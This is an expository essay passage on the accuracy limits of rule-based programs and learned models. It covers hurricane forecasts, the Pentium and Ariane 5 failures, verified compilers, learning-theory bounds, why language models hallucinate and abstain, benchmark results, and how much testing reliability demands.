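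The result is less one-sided for a storm's strength, because DeepMind's model was only as accurate as the official forecast in early September. HCCA, a blend of models that corrects for each one's known biases, did better than both. Another machine-learning model, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, had been worse at predicting strength than a simple forecast based on past averages. Its developers released a correction in August that cut the error to a third in tests on 2025 storms.

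A model with a smaller average error can still be less consistent, which matters to officials who have to decide whether to evacuate an island. DeepMind's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September, jumped around from one run to the next. Franklin thought the official forecast settled on the right track sooner, even though DeepMind's average error was much smaller.

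The learned model also depends heavily on the equations. Dan Brown of the National Hurricane Center told AFP that physics-based models had built the baseline on which the AI models trained (The Straits Times, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026). *Why AI has trouble predicting the fury of hurricane intensity* (Kieu, 2026) explains that direct observations are sparse over the open ocean, where much of a hurricane's development happens, so model builders fill the gaps with simulations. The simulations are also approximate, because knowledge of the atmosphere is incomplete.

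Those approximations also explain how a program with well-founded rules can be less accurate than a learned model. The physicists' equations may be sound, but a program that solves them has to start from patchy measurements and simplify what happens between the points of its grid. The correct answer is whatever the storm does next, which no specification can supply in advance. The learned model faces the same problem, and its three-day forecasts still missed a storm's position by around 100 km on average. For this task, though, the second group's argument more than holds, because the rules are less accurate than the learned model, at least in predicting a storm's track.

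### Two failures in ordinary code

Division is about as well specified as a task can be. Under the usual standard for computer arithmetic, the result should be accurate to the last binary digit, but Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, got some divisions wrong. Its division method was built into the chip, but people had written out every step. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) reconstructs the fault from the pattern of transistors under a microscope.

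The Pentium worked out a quotient one digit at a time, as in long division, but in base 4 and with the digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. At each step it had a remainder *p* and a divisor *d*. It looked up a digit *q* in a table, subtracted *q* × *d* from *p*, and multiplied the result by 4 to get the next remainder. The digit did not have to be exact, since a later negative digit could make up for one that was slightly too large. But *p*/*d* had to stay between −8/3 and 8/3.

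Suppose *p*/*d* is 2.2. Subtracting the digit 2 leaves 0.2, and multiplying by 4 gives 0.8, which is well within the limits. Subtracting 0 instead leaves 2.2, which becomes 8.8, too large for later digits to correct. Five of the 2,048 entries in the Pentium's table contained 0 instead of 2.

Intel said that a script had dropped the five entries while loading the table into the chip's circuitry. *Intel's $475 million error* traces the omission to a mathematical mistake instead. To save time, the chip looked up entries in the table using a shortened value of *p* that could be one table cell, or 1/8, too low. The engineers therefore had to lower some of the boundaries between regions of the table by 1/8. They also lowered the top boundary of the region for the digit 2, which should have stayed where it was. This left out 16 entries, but only five of them mattered.

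Only about one random division in 9 billion reached a bad entry, and the error was usually in the ninth or tenth decimal digit. The chip was therefore extremely accurate on average, but not in the worst case, since a faulty Pentium got 1 ÷ 824,633,702,441 wrong every time. Intel estimated that a typical user would encounter the error once in 27,000 years, while IBM estimated that customers could encounter it every few days. The two companies made different assumptions about the numbers that people divide. Intel eventually replaced the chips at a cost of $475 million.

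The specification of division was correct, but the engineers made a mistake in implementing it. Checking all 2,048 entries would have exposed the mistake only if the check used the correct boundaries rather than the one Intel had used.

The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket had a different kind of cause. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the guidance units, which measure the rocket's position and movement:

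1. A routine for aligning the guidance units before launch kept running after lift-off. It had a use there on the older Ariane 4, in case of a late hold in the countdown, but none on Ariane 5.
2. The routine tried to convert a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, a detail of the inquiry report that This Day in Aviation's *4 June 1996, 12:34:38 UTC, T + 00:00:39* quotes. A 16-bit signed integer cannot exceed 32,767, and the number was too large.
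3. The program had no protection against this error, so the backup unit shut down. The active unit, which ran identical software, did the same about 0.05 seconds later.
4. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the rocket's main computer treated as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.
5. The rocket turned sharply and the force of the air tore it apart.

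The engineers had known that conversions of this kind could fail, and had identified seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload under 80%. They reasoned that those three values were either physically limited or had a large margin. This was true of horizontal velocity on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built it up five times as fast.

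Nobody caught the mistake because the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the specification for the guidance units. The supplier therefore never tested a unit on that path, and the full-flight simulations used stand-ins for the real units. The specification also required the processor to stop after any such error, on the assumption that only a random hardware fault would cause one and that the backup would take over. The board attributed the loss to "specification and design errors". The rocket would probably still have been lost even if programmers had proved that the code met its specification in every detail.

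The same code had worked on every Ariane 4 flight, just as the every-fourth-year shortcut works for every year from 1901 to 2099. Rule-based programs, like learned models, can fail when the inputs they receive in use differ from those they were built or tested for, which is called *distribution shift* in machine learning. But the remedy for the Ariane failure was more direct than it would be for a learned model, because the board could find the unprotected conversion in the code, explain it and recommend switching the routine off at lift-off.

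### Programs with proofs

Both failures got past extensive reviews and tests. *Formal verification* goes further than reviews and tests by proving mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set. The best evidence of its benefit to ordinary software comes from compilers.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports on three years of testing compilers for the programming language C. The researchers' tool, Csmith, generated random C programs, each with exactly one correct meaning under the C standard. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's version printed a different number from the others, that compiler was probably at fault, so the researchers didn't need to work out the right answer beforehand.

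"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler tested produced wrong code for some valid program without a warning. One version of GCC, a widely used compiler, compiled a short function so that it treated 1 as greater than 255. The usual advice after such an error is to turn off the compiler's optimisations, the steps that make code faster, but 11 of the wrong-code bugs in GCC and its rival LLVM appeared with optimisation off.

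These errors were rare in the newest versions. On a million random programs, Yang and colleagues measured a wrong-code rate of 0.0054% for GCC 4.5 and 0.0002% for LLVM 2.8, although one earlier LLVM release had reached 7.5%. Ordinary code this good is far more accurate than XCON was, but even these compilers, which people wrote to follow a detailed standard, sometimes produced wrong code.

CompCert is a C compiler whose developers have proved much of it correct, and a computer checked their proof. They proved, roughly, that whenever CompCert translates a source program that has a defined meaning, the translation behaves as the source program prescribes. The proof assumes that the developers described C and the machine's language correctly, and it does not cover every part of the compiler.

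Csmith found errors in exactly those places. Six wrong-code bugs were in the unproved front end, the part that reads the source program. Two more came from CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the 16-bit limit on one field. CompCert could therefore produce a number too large for it, much like the Ariane code. Its developers had assumed that the next tool in the chain would reject such a number, and it did. Yang and colleagues also found a handful of crashes.

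What they did not find was an error in the middle part of CompCert, where optimisations take place and where every other compiler had bugs. After their reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end. Yang and colleagues then spent about six years of processor time on the version under development in early 2011 and found no wrong code at all. No other compiler in the study passed that test. (The gap later narrowed. In a run of a million random programs on CompCert 2.1, GCC and Clang, which is LLVM's C compiler, none of the three produced detectable errors.)

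The other standard example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the part of the system that controls access to the processor and memory. Its developers proved that the kernel's C code follows its formal specification in every situation the specification covers. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some hand-written machine-level code were correct. Yang and colleagues point out that a faulty compiler can undermine such a proof, because the machine runs the compiler's output, not the verified C code. A verified compiler solves part of this problem, but the processor can still be faulty. Some Pentium processors, for example, divided certain numbers incorrectly.

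The two proofs also don't establish that the specification is correct. Programmers could prove that a weekday function conforms to the Excel date standard, and it would still wrongly return Sunday for 1 January 1900.

### When rules reach full accuracy

A rule-based program is right every time if its specification gives the correct output for every allowed input and someone has proved that the program meets the specification or checked its output for every allowed input. The compiler and hardware also have to work correctly.

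Trying every input is practical for small tasks. The leap-year program needs 400 checks. A function of one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, which a computer can check in about 72 minutes at a million a second. Dividing one 64-bit number by another has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, too many to check, so only a proof can establish full accuracy. Both checks and proofs need a specification of the correct output, and nobody can write one for treating a patient with meningitis or forecasting a hurricane five days from land.

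## Does learning from limited data always leave some error?

Whether a learned model can be right on every input outside its training examples depends on the task. No number of examples is enough for some tasks, but for others about a hundred examples determine the correct answer for more inputs than any computer could list.

### Three sources of error

A model's true error has three parts. *Irreducible error* is the error that even the best possible predictor makes, because the input does not fully determine the answer. *Approximation error* arises when none of the functions the model can represent is as good as that predictor. *Estimation error* arises when there are too few examples to identify the best of those functions.

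Write *L(h)* for the true error of the trained model *h*, and *L\** for the true error of the best possible predictor. Let *H* be the family of all functions that the model can represent, and let *L*<sub>H</sub> be the lowest true error in that family. Then:

$$L(h) = \underbrace{L^*}_{\text{irreducible}} + \underbrace{(L_H - L^*)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{(L(h) - L_H)}_{\text{estimation}}$$

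Suppose the newcomer from the earlier example wants to predict which papayas taste good from softness alone. Softness runs from grade 1 to grade 10, and all grades are equally common. In grades 4 to 7, 90% of papayas are tasty, compared with 10% in the other grades.

1. The best possible predictor answers "tasty" for grades 4 to 7 and "not tasty" otherwise. It is wrong about 10% of papayas in every grade, so the irreducible error is 10%.
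2. Suppose the model can only represent rules with one cut-off, of the form "tasty from grade *c* upwards". The best cut-off is 4. That rule is wrong about 10% of papayas in grades 1 to 7 and 90% in grades 8 to 10, which comes to 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 90% = 34%. The approximation error is 24 points.
3. The newcomer has tasted only a few papayas, and those in grade 4 happened to be bad, so training picks a cut-off of 5. The model is now wrong about 90% of grade 4 instead of 10%, which adds an estimation error of 8 points.

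The total is 42%. More papayas would remove the last 8 points. A family of rules with two cut-offs would remove the 24 points, although the newcomer would then need more papayas to place both cut-offs well. Neither change would reduce the remaining 10 points, because two papayas of the same softness can taste different. Only another clue, such as colour, might do that.

The same error calculation applies to hand-written rules. An islander who wrote "tasty from grade 5 upwards" from memory would also be wrong 42% of the time. One who knew the true pattern could write down both cut-offs without tasting anything and be wrong only 10% of the time, but no rule based on softness alone could do better. For leap years, the irreducible error is zero because the year determines the answer.

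### What the examples leave open

Suppose the irreducible error is zero and the model can represent every possible function, so that limited data is the only source of error. A task with three yes-or-no clues and a yes-or-no answer has 8 possible inputs and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. After the learner has seen the right answers for 5 inputs, 8 rules still fit, one for each combination of answers for the other 3 inputs. For each unseen input, four of these rules give "yes" and four give "no", so any prediction is wrong under half of them.

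The *no-free-lunch theorem* generalises this. Averaged over all possible rules, every learning method gets half of the unseen inputs wrong. If all inputs are equally likely and the examples cover at most half of them, the average true error is therefore at least 25%. So every method has an expected error of at least 25% on some rule, even though a perfect function for that rule exists.

The theorem proves that a learner has to assume something about the task beyond the examples, and the model can go wrong wherever that assumption fails. It does not prove that a pedestrian detector must make errors, because it gives every possible rule the same weight. Under a typical rule, changing a single point in a picture would change the correct answer from "pedestrian" to "lamp post" about half the time. On real tasks, similar inputs usually have the same answer, and learning methods exploit this.

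A person who wrote rules from the same five answers would do no better. The leap-year programmer is exempt from the theorem only because the specification gives the answer for every year.

### How many examples are enough

Restricting the family of functions is one way to build in an assumption. Suppose the family *H* is finite and one of its functions is perfect. The learner picks any function that fits all *m* examples. The pick is *probably approximately correct* if, with probability at least 1 − *d*, its true error is no more than *ε*. The following number of random examples is enough:

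$$m \geq \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{d}\right)$$

The proof takes three steps:

1. A function with a true error above *ε* fits one random example with probability below 1 − *ε*. It fits all *m* with probability below (1 − *ε*)<sup>m</sup>, which is at most *e*<sup>−εm</sup>.
2. The family contains at most |*H*| such functions, so the probability that any of them fits every example is at most |*H*| × *e*<sup>−εm</sup>.
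3. Requiring this to be no more than *d* and solving for *m* gives the bound.

With 2¹⁰⁰ functions, a target error of 1% and 95% confidence, ln|*H*| is 69.3 and ln(1/*d*) is 3.0. The learner needs (69.3 + 3.0) / 0.01, or only about 7,231 examples, to choose among more than 10³⁰ functions. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.95% takes only about 460 more. Reducing the error takes far more data. At 95% confidence, an error of 0.1% requires about 72,310 examples and an error of 0.01% about 723,000. At *ε* = 0 the formula divides by zero, so no finite number of examples guarantees full accuracy.

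The bound assumes that the examples are correctly labeled and come from the same conditions in which the system will be used, though distribution shift can make the second assumption false. The bound gives a sufficient number of examples, and a learner may need far fewer. A network with 100 million weights of 16 bits each could represent up to 2<sup>1,600,000,000</sup> functions, and for that many the formula gives about 110 billion examples to reach an error of 1%. Image classifiers of that size work well after training on a few million pictures, so the bound is a poor estimate of how many examples they need.

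### A rule that examples can settle completely

A guarantee that never reaches zero does not mean that the error never does. A *parity rule* on *n* bits selects some of the *n* positions and answers 1 if an odd number of the bits in those positions are 1. Suppose *n* is 3 and the hidden rule uses positions 1 and 3. The learner knows only that some parity rule applies, and sees three examples:

- The answer for 110 is 1, so the rule uses exactly one of positions 1 and 2.
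- The answer for 011 is 1, so the rule uses exactly one of positions 2 and 3.
- The answer for 111 is 0, so the rule uses an even number of positions in total.

The rule uses exactly one of positions 1 and 2, so it must also use position 3 to make the total even. It therefore uses position 1 and not position 2. The learner is now right on all eight inputs, including the five it never saw.

With 100 bits there are 2¹⁰⁰ parity rules, as many as there were functions in the earlier calculation. Any two of them disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so each random example rules out a given wrong rule with probability 1/2. After 105 examples, the probability that any wrong rule still fits is at most 2¹⁰⁰ / 2¹⁰⁵, or about 3%. So 105 examples give zero error on about 10³⁰ inputs with better than 95% confidence, whereas the general bound requires 7,231 examples to reduce the error to 1%.

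Random examples quickly rule out a wrong parity rule because it gives the wrong answer half the time. A candidate function for detecting pedestrians may be wrong only for wheelchair users at dusk, so ruling it out takes many more examples. The learner also has to know from the start that the answer is a parity rule, and that knowledge is most of a specification. A programmer who writes the rule and uses 105 examples only to determine the positions has produced something close to a rule-based program. Even then, a single wrong label can lead the learner to the wrong rule or leave no rule that fits the examples.

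### Why language models make up facts

Language models, the learned models behind chatbots, train on text that contains both regular patterns, such as spelling and grammar, and arbitrary facts, such as birthdays. If the text doesn't include a person's date of birth, a model cannot work it out from other people's. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

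Their theory concerns *base models*, which have been through the first stage of training, where a model learns to predict text, but not the later stages that turn it into an assistant. It assumes ideal training text with no falsehoods in it. The argument links writing true statements to an easier task, which is judging whether a given statement is true:

1. Divide all plausible texts into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that it produces a text from *E*.
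2. Set up a test in which half of the texts are valid ones, drawn as they occur in the training data, and half are errors picked at random from *E*.
3. Use the base model as the judge. It counts a text as valid if it would produce that text with a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Call the share of the test that it misjudges err<sub>iiv</sub>, for "is it valid".
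4. The two error rates then obey the following bound:

$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The number *δ* measures *miscalibration*, the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts it counts as valid and the share of the training data those texts make up.

The factor of 2 comes from treating the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. If the judge accepts a false text, that text made up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model produces it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, which is more than twice as much. If the judge rejects valid texts, the model gives each of them a low probability, although together they may make up a large share of the training data. A well-calibrated model must give low-probability texts the same total share as they have in the training data. Valid texts can account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that share, so the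 rest goes to errors.

Ignoring leap days, a question about one person's birthday has one valid answer and 364 errors. If the birthday never appears in the training data, the model has no basis for preferring any date, so it gives each a probability of 1/365. This is below the judge's threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one, and misjudges half of the test. Since the judge accepts nothing, *δ* is zero. The bound is 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which matches how often a model that picks a date at random is wrong.

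Kalai and colleagues then estimate how often such gaps occur. They use a method of Alan Turing's that takes the probability that the next item is new to be roughly the share of the sample made up of items seen exactly once. If 200 of 1,000 birthday mentions are of people mentioned only once, about 20% of further mentions will be of someone new. So if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

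The full theorem subtracts correction terms that shrink as the training data grows. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version in *Nature*, also gives these terms. The guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 7.7% with a million training examples and about 18.9% with a billion, minus any miscalibration in both cases. The theorem also shows that an efficient method can achieve an error rate close to 20%, so that is about the lowest rate a calibrated base model can reach on facts without a pattern.

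In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship in controlled simulations. The hallucination rate started near zero and rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen only once. They also tested the role of *δ* by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the data, to make the model miscalibrated. This halved the hallucination rate in some cases.

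Birthdays are a case of estimation error, and Kalai and colleagues also give examples of the other two kinds. Their example of approximation error is older language models that chose each word from the previous two alone. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so such a model makes the same prediction after either one. If both openings are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time when choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", however much text it trains on.

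They also classify letter-counting mistakes this way. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, partly because models receive words in chunks such as "EEP" rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D. Irreducible error occurs when, for example, a user asks about "phones" but means landlines, because nothing in the question shows which kind of phone is meant.

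### Models that decline to answer

A program that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood, and the bound allows for this. Suppose that when a birthday comes up, the training text gives a date 90% of the time and "I don't know" the other 10%. The program that always declines puts all its probability on a response that makes up 10% of the training data, so its *δ* is 0.9. As a judge, it rejects every true date, and true dates make up 45% of the test. The bound is then 2 × 0.45 − 2/364 − 0.9, which is slightly below zero, so it doesn't require the program to make any errors.

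A more useful program could look up answers to a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, pass sums like 3 + 8 to a calculator, and decline everything else. Kalai and colleagues use this example to argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. The program is rule-based, and it is accurate because it answers very little. Adding more admissions of ignorance to the training text would not have the same effect, since a calibrated base model declines about as often as the text does, no matter how much it doesn't know. The model has to learn to decline in later training, which makes it less calibrated.

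OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* concludes from the theory that hallucinations are avoidable, because a model can abstain. It also concludes that accuracy over all questions will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer.

Kalai and colleagues argue that chatbots still guess because of how developers score them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score (0.01) than "I don't know" (0). Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

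On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and declined to answer 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined 63.2%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made almost four times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues ran an experiment on four leading models of 2025 to measure what caution costs. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did not, it abstained. The table gives each model's accuracy, and its average score when a wrong answer costs one point, without and with this check:

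| Model | Accuracy without check | Accuracy with check | Score with penalty, without check | Score with penalty, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised its score once wrong answers lost points, so a developer who wants to top an accuracy ranking would leave it out. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses *L* points and a model is right with probability *p*, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* points on average, which is positive only if *p* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 3 points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. The four models were far too confident to follow this rule. Without the check,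 all of them scored below zero with penalties of 3 or 9 points, even though the question stated the penalty. They would have scored higher by declining every question.

Language models already contain some of the information they need to decline questions they can't answer. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten small language models on answerable and unanswerable questions. Just before a model produced its first word, they compared its score for the most likely opening of an answer with its score for the most likely opening of an "I don't know" response. The difference distinguished the two kinds of question much better than chance, but the models still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions on average. A small additional model they trained on these internal signals made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often.

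### Limits that apply to every program

Kalai and colleagues' bound depends on the data, but Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) set out in *Hallucination is Inevitable* to prove that no language model can be free of hallucination, whatever its design or training data. They treat a language model as a *computable* function, meaning one that some program can work out in a finite time for every input. They define a hallucination as any answer that differs from that of a "ground truth" function, which gives the one correct answer to every input.

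The proof is a diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor first used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose a program can list all the models in question, including every stage of their training. Number the possible inputs as well, and record every model's answer to every input. Then define the truth so that it differs from the first model's answer to the first input, from the second model's answer to the second input, and so on. In this small example, the truth is always the diagonal answer plus one:

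| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 4 | **2** | 1 |
| Model 3 | 5 | 7 | **9** |
| Truth | 5 | 3 | 10 |

Every model on the list is wrong at least once. A variation of the argument makes each model wrong on infinitely many inputs, by choosing a correct answer for the nth input that differs from the answers of the first n models. The argument also works for a list of one model, so every computable model hallucinates for some choice of correct answers.

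The proof does not depend on how the models were made. It applies equally to a list of expert systems, so it gives no reason to expect more errors from a learned model than from a rule-based program. The truth in the proof is constructed so that every model on the list makes errors. Since that truth is computable, a program outside the list could get it right every time, though a different truth would make that program fail too. Like the no-free-lunch theorem, the result rules out a method that succeeds on every conceivable task, but it leaves open whether one can succeed on a particular task that people care about.

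Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the theorem in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, but deny that it matters in practice. An infinite set of inputs can have a tiny total probability. If the first input comes up half the time, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on, a model that is wrong on every input after the twentieth makes infinitely many errors, yet a user will see an error only about once in a million questions.

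They prove that enough training data can push the probability of hallucination as low as anyone likes, whatever the correct answers are. Their proof uses a program that memorises every question in the training data with its answer, much like the papaya predictor, and returns a blank for everything else. This works if the list of memorised answers is long enough. For the leap-year rule, about 3,600 random examples would cover all 400 cases with 95% confidence. The method is impractical for text, because there are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters made of lower-case letters and spaces, and the data requirement grows exponentially with length.

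Suzuki and colleagues also show that, in the worst case, no other method can use much less data without making assumptions about language. They conclude that researchers should make such assumptions. The theorem therefore refutes the claim that hallucination must be frequent, but it doesn't provide a practical way to make hallucination rare. It also holds only if all the training answers are correct and the training questions come from the conditions in which the system will be used.

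Suzuki and colleagues concede that how small a probability must be to count as negligible depends on the application. They point out that information theorists routinely ignore events whose probability can be made as small as desired. But Intel's customers objected to the Pentium's division errors, even though these were very rare.

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) presents a different kind of impossibility result, which is narrower than the title suggests. Karpowicz models the parts of a language model as competitors, each with some of the relevant knowledge. When they contest the same fact, no way of combining them can simultaneously report their knowledge truthfully, add no confidence of its own, keep every relevant part involved and give the best available answer. The proof establishes excess confidence under those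 conditions, but a correct answer can also come with too much confidence, so the result sets no minimum error rate.

### What abstention costs

Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, examines how these limits change when a system may decline to answer. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, so any system that must answer yes or no to every such question will get some wrong. A system that may abstain can avoid all errors by never answering, so Imamura asks how many questions a system can be guaranteed to answer without making any errors.

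For some pairs of question types, no program that always finishes can answer every question correctly, even if every question in both types has a definite answer. A standard example is programs that stop and print 1 and programs that stop and print 0. Suppose a checker always finishes, answers "yes" for every program of the first type and "no" for every program of the second, and may abstain on all other programs. Then someone can write a program *P* that runs the checker on *P*'s own code, prints 0 if the checker answers "yes", and prints 1 otherwise.

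- If the checker answers "yes", *P* prints 0, so the answer should have been "no".
- If the checker answers "no", *P* prints 1, so the answer should have been "yes".
- If the checker abstains, *P* prints 1, so the checker has failed to answer a question that it was supposed to cover.

So the checker cannot exist. Any real checker must either make some errors or leave out some questions that have a definite answer. Imamura gives a similar example from mathematics, where no program can answer "yes" to every statement provable in a sufficiently rich theory and "no" to every statement the theory refutes. The argument depends only on inputs and outputs, and Imamura notes that the system may be "neural, symbolic, statistical, rule-based, or hybrid".

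This limit does not apply to many tasks. Imamura mentions arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, for which an algorithm can determine whether each statement is true. The limit also does not apply when the number of possible inputs is finite, because a large enough table could in principle hold all the answers. There are only finitely many possible camera pictures with a fixed number of pixels, so if every picture has a correct label, some program labels them all correctly. Pedestrian detectors therefore make mistakes because such a program is hard to find from a limited set of pictures, not because of a limit on computability.

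### How often leading models are wrong

Measurements of current models also show the trade-off between errors and coverage, although here it arises for practical rather than logical reasons. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced a test of factual recall with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Their employer, the testing company Artificial Analysis, released a revised version in October 2026 without the questions that had become too easy.

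The company reports a *hallucination rate*, and the name is easy to misread. It is not the share of all questions that a model gets wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly correct} + \text{declined}}$$

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. A model that answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly and the other 10 incorrectly has a hallucination rate of 100%.

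In autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, answering 68% of all questions correctly. A third measure, the net score, rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores abstentions. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

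Artificial Analysis does not list abstention rates among these headline results, but they follow approximately from the other figures if the net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

(The figures for Gemini 4 Carbon add up to 101% because of rounding.) Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly but also gave more than four times as many wrong answers. A developer who ranks models by accuracy would choose it, while a user who cannot check the answers might prefer Gemini 4 Carbon. Gemini 4 Argon's rate of 4% came with a greater loss of correct answers. Its net score was outside the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly and declined or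 only partly answered about half or more.

Because these questions are hard, the figures are a poor guide to error rates in ordinary use, but they do show how quickly models have improved. When the test first appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more correct answers than wrong ones. In an Artificial Analysis ranking from earlier in 2026, the lowest hallucination rate was 17% and the highest accuracy was 57%. The best net score has risen from near zero to 54, which probably understates the improvement, because most models score lower on the revised set of questions than on the old one.

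## Can testing show that a model is accurate enough?

Artificial Analysis needed only a few thousand questions to measure error rates of several per cent. An aircraft computer or a driverless car must fail far less often. To show by testing that it does, engineers have to try every input, find a few inputs that represent all the others, or run an enormous number of random trials.

### Tests that stand for many inputs

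A computer that runs a billion tests a second can try all 4.3 billion values of a 32-bit number in about four seconds. Two 64-bit numbers have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ combinations, which would take about 10²² years at the same speed. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers in all. Each number can take 256 values, so there are 256<sup>150,528</sup> possible images, or about 10<sup>362,507</sup>. Most of them are noise that no camera would record, but there are still far too many realistic images to test.

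Learned models differ from ordinary code in how much a tester can infer from one correct answer. Both can have too many inputs to test them all. Nobody can try every division of two 64-bit numbers, for example, and Felderer and Ramler note that testers can't fully exercise even a moderately complex system of either kind.

The leap-year program has four steps, and every year ends at one of them. The years 2019 and 2023 take the same path through the code, so a test of one also covers the other. Four tests, such as 2000, 1900, 2024 and 2023, cover every path. Testers call a group of inputs that take the same path an *equivalence class*. Code often shows where one class ends and the next begins. Anyone who read the Ariane guidance code looking for such boundaries would have seen a conversion to a 16-bit integer and tried 32,767 and 32,768, and the second value would have shut the unit down on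 the ground.

Reading the code is not enough to choose the tests. The shortcut that makes every fourth year a leap year has only two paths, and it passes a test of each with 2023 and 2024. Nothing in that code suggests that 1900 is special, but century years appear in the specification, so testers derive classes of inputs from it as well.

For a pedestrian detector, engineers have no complete specification from which to derive classes of input. The code doesn't supply them either, because a typical image network puts every picture through the same sequence of multiplications and additions. Many networks do divide their inputs in one sense. Their units are either on or off for a given picture, and the pattern of on and off units determines the formula that turns the picture into scores. But 1,000 such units allow up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰¹, and two pictures with the same pattern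 can still get different answers. A correct answer on one picture therefore doesn't guarantee a correct answer on another.

### What a run without failures proves

Random testing does not require equivalence classes, only independent trials drawn from the conditions in which people will use the system. The arithmetic is the same for a learned model and a rule-based program.

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial. It then passes *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, set this probability to 5%:

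$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* for small *p*. If the true error rate were above 3/*n*, a run with no errors would have had less than a 5% chance, so 3/*n* is the 95% upper bound. A detector that makes no mistakes on 10,000 pictures could still have a true error rate of 0.03%. Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many tests, just as lowering the error tenfold took ten times as many examples in the bound for learning.

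A common target for critical aircraft systems is one failure per billion hours. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating that rate takes 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years for one system, or 34 years for 10,000 systems running day and night.

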